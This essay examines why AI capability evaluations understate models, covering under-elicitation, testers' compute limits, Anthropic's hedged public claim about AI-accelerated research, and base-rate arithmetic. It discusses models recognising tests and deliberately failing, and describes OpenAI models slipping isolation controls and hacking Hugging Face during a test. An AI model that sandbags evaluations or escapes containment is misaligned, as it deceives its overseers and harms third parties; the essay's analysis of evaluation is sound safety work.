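Todd's review dates from October 2026, which makes the record look more one-sided than it is. By then, a year-end forecast of a rising quantity could already have proved too low, but not too high. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion in annualised revenue for the leading AI companies may yet prove too high. In his formal forecasts, three outcomes fell within his stated ranges, and the two that fell outside were both much higher than he expected. Two misses would fall on the same side half the time by chance. The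 mathematics and programming scores also rose together, so underestimating them was closer to a single error about a general surge than to several independent errors.

### What tests failed to bring out

Forecasts that closely follow test scores will be too low if the scores are too low. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had left basic elicitation methods out of some tests, including taking the best of several answers and chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons in steps before it answers. Anthropic judged the risk of substantial under-elicitation to be low and began tracking such gaps. Still, these omissions can make a large difference. If a model solves a task in 10% of attempts and the user can recognise a correct solution, ten independent attempts will produce at least one correct solution about 65% of the time.

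OpenAI's more recent tests have had similar problems. ChatGPT agent scored below the older o3 on two tests because it answered too early. On one biology test, whether GPT-6 Astra reached the warning level depended on how OpenAI treated refusals.

Tests can also underestimate a model when testers use less computing than later users. The UK AI Security Institute limits how much text a model may process in hacking tasks, which lowers success rates, so a user with a larger budget could succeed more often with the same model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's informal remark that AI companies use something like 10,000 times as much computing with their models as the public does. If a behaviour appears on average once in 10,000 attempts, a tester who makes 100 attempts has a 1% chance of seeing it, while a user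 who makes 10,000 has a 63% chance.

Better prompts and bigger budgets may not help if a model recognises that it is being tested and holds back. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It lists as limitations of this argument that covert capabilities may be stronger, and that models may recognise tests more often, than the company believes. This admission of uncertainty is much weaker evidence than a demonstration that a model had hidden a dangerous skill.

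Even a small chance that a model hides its ability can undermine a strong test. Suppose the developer starts from an 11% probability that the model is capable and runs the thorough test, which detects 99% of capable models and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. A clean result lowers the probability to about 0.1%. If one capable model in ten recognises the test and deliberately fails, the detection rate drops to 89% and a clean result lowers the probability only to 1.4%. At a loss ratio of 100, the developer then has to keep the safeguards. More questions of the same kind would not help, because the same models would fail those too.

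### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic had much better evidence about how much AI was speeding up its own research, but still published a mild interpretation of it. Faster research is a safety concern because dangerous capabilities could arrive before developers have safeguards for them, so Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. The April 2026 version clarified that this means doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve, which is much harder than doubling researchers' productivity.

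Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out the two conditions in the version that took effect in July 2026. Anthropic must observe or expect capabilities improving at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research. The speedup must plausibly be due to AI automating the research rather than to growth in computing or other inputs.

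Anthropic's public report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a confidential version, which METR read, was less certain. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the overall figure exceeded 2. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

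METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed low catastrophic risk. Unlike Anthropic, it found it plausible that those models had already crossed the capability threshold. A company can therefore assess the risk correctly and still understate a capability.

The central value of METR's estimate for October leaves out much of the uncertainty. METR estimated that benchmark scores were rising at about 1.9 times their earlier rate, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If the uncertainty follows a normal curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the true figure was above 2 is roughly 40%. The interval itself is too narrow, because it covers only errors in the models' scores. Different assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them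 fitted the data about equally well.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. They subjectively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase in speed.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks these findings show that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. That interpretation is reasonable but uncertain. Anthropic may have been progressing unusually slowly before late 2025, which would exaggerate the acceleration, and the policy compares current progress with the fastest earlier rate. Also, if AI caused 80% of an increase in the rate of progress from 1 to 2, AI alone would have raised the rate to 1.8. Whether that meets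 the second condition depends on how strictly Anthropic interprets it.

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. Cotra's model of research shows how this could be consistent with a doubling of progress overall. Experiments also need computing, so if labour and computing matter equally, software discoveries speed up only by the square root of the increase in labour:

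√12 ≈ 3.5

Discoveries are also only one source of progress, alongside larger training runs. If discoveries provided half of earlier progress, the overall rate would rise to 0.5 × 3.5 + 0.5, or about 2.2 times its old level. It would be somewhat lower if new ideas are becoming harder to find. Treating the 12 as the acceleration would badly overestimate it, but the poll gives little support for the claim that the effect was small.

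Outsiders had less evidence. Mowshowitz points out that the scores of public models were compatible with a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. Including unreleased models made a lasting acceleration much more plausible. METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. Readers can therefore check only part of METR's case.

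In a securities filing in the first week of November, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, it said that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. This is consistent with the August report, because the policy counts expected progress as well as observed progress. Counting expected progress works much like a safety buffer, since the company can respond before the full acceleration has happened.

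### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face during an internal OpenAI test of their hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models were running with reduced safeguards and got past controls meant to isolate them. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

The incident is better evidence that OpenAI overestimated its controls than that it underestimated the models' abilities. Barry (2026) writes in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* that expert assessments and hacking benchmarks had already led Epoch AI to expect that leading models could carry out this kind of attack. OpenAI's Critical threshold also refers to many well-protected systems, so a model below that threshold could have broken into one company. When OpenAI announced stricter controls in August, it mentioned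 the incident and the early evidence about Astra as separate developments.

Still, the incident was a reason to recheck earlier ratings. If a developer had given a model a 5% chance of being Critical, and such a break-in were twice as likely from a Critical model as from a model below that level, the probability would rise to about 10%. That would justify more testing, but it would not show that the original rating was wrong.

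### Matching the remedy to the cause

Forecasters who gave too much weight to an old rate of progress need a better prior. They can give the recent trend more weight and record their predictions to check whether they keep erring in the same direction. Todd wrote that his forecasts became more accurate after he corrected his assumptions in late 2025. Reducing shrinkage everywhere would be a mistake, because it would also make forecasts more sensitive to lucky scores.

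A better prior does little to correct for a test that understates what models can do, because weak prompts lower the trend along with the scores. The developer needs to retest the model with better elicitation or a different kind of test. The change in results shows how large the bias was, and a developer who retests several models this way can also correct older scores.

Anthropic's private report contained the doubts that its public report left out, so neither a better prior nor a better test would have removed the discrepancy. A company has a commercial reason to describe its models as below a threshold, but METR's findings don't establish a motive. Anthropic may also have chosen the wording to simplify an uncertain estimate. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes how the same report raised the company's estimate of misalignment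 risk from "very low" to "low", so the report did not play down every risk. A company preparing to sell shares may also benefit from telling investors that its research is accelerating.

Whatever the motive, the remedy is to let outsiders compare the public conclusion with the private evidence, as METR did. Publishing a probability instead of a verdict would also help, because "about a 40% chance that the factor exceeds 2" is harder to misread than "not yet". Better tests are still needed, since outside reviewers can't correct an error that is also in the company's own data.

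### Why misses are easier to see

The Forecasting Research Institute asked about 13 scenarios in which models gained some capability, and models soon met one and probably another. A forecast of 2032 for one of the remaining scenarios could prove too slow at any time before then, but nobody can confirm that it was right until 2032. A count taken today will therefore overstate the share of forecasts that were too slow.

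Similarly, when a developer wrongly clears a model, someone may later demonstrate the capability and publicise the mistake, but a correct decision to clear a harmless model seldom makes the news. In the original virology example, with 1,000 models and a 2% base rate, the test cleared 890 models, eight of which had the capability. A reader who heard only about failures would know of at most those eight and none of the 882 that the test cleared correctly.

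Those eight are fewer than 1% of the models with clean results, but they are 40% of the 20 capable models. Clean results were right more than 99% of the time mainly because the base rate was low. If half of the 1,000 models had the capability, the same test would give 650 clean results, and 200 of them, or 31%, would be wrong.
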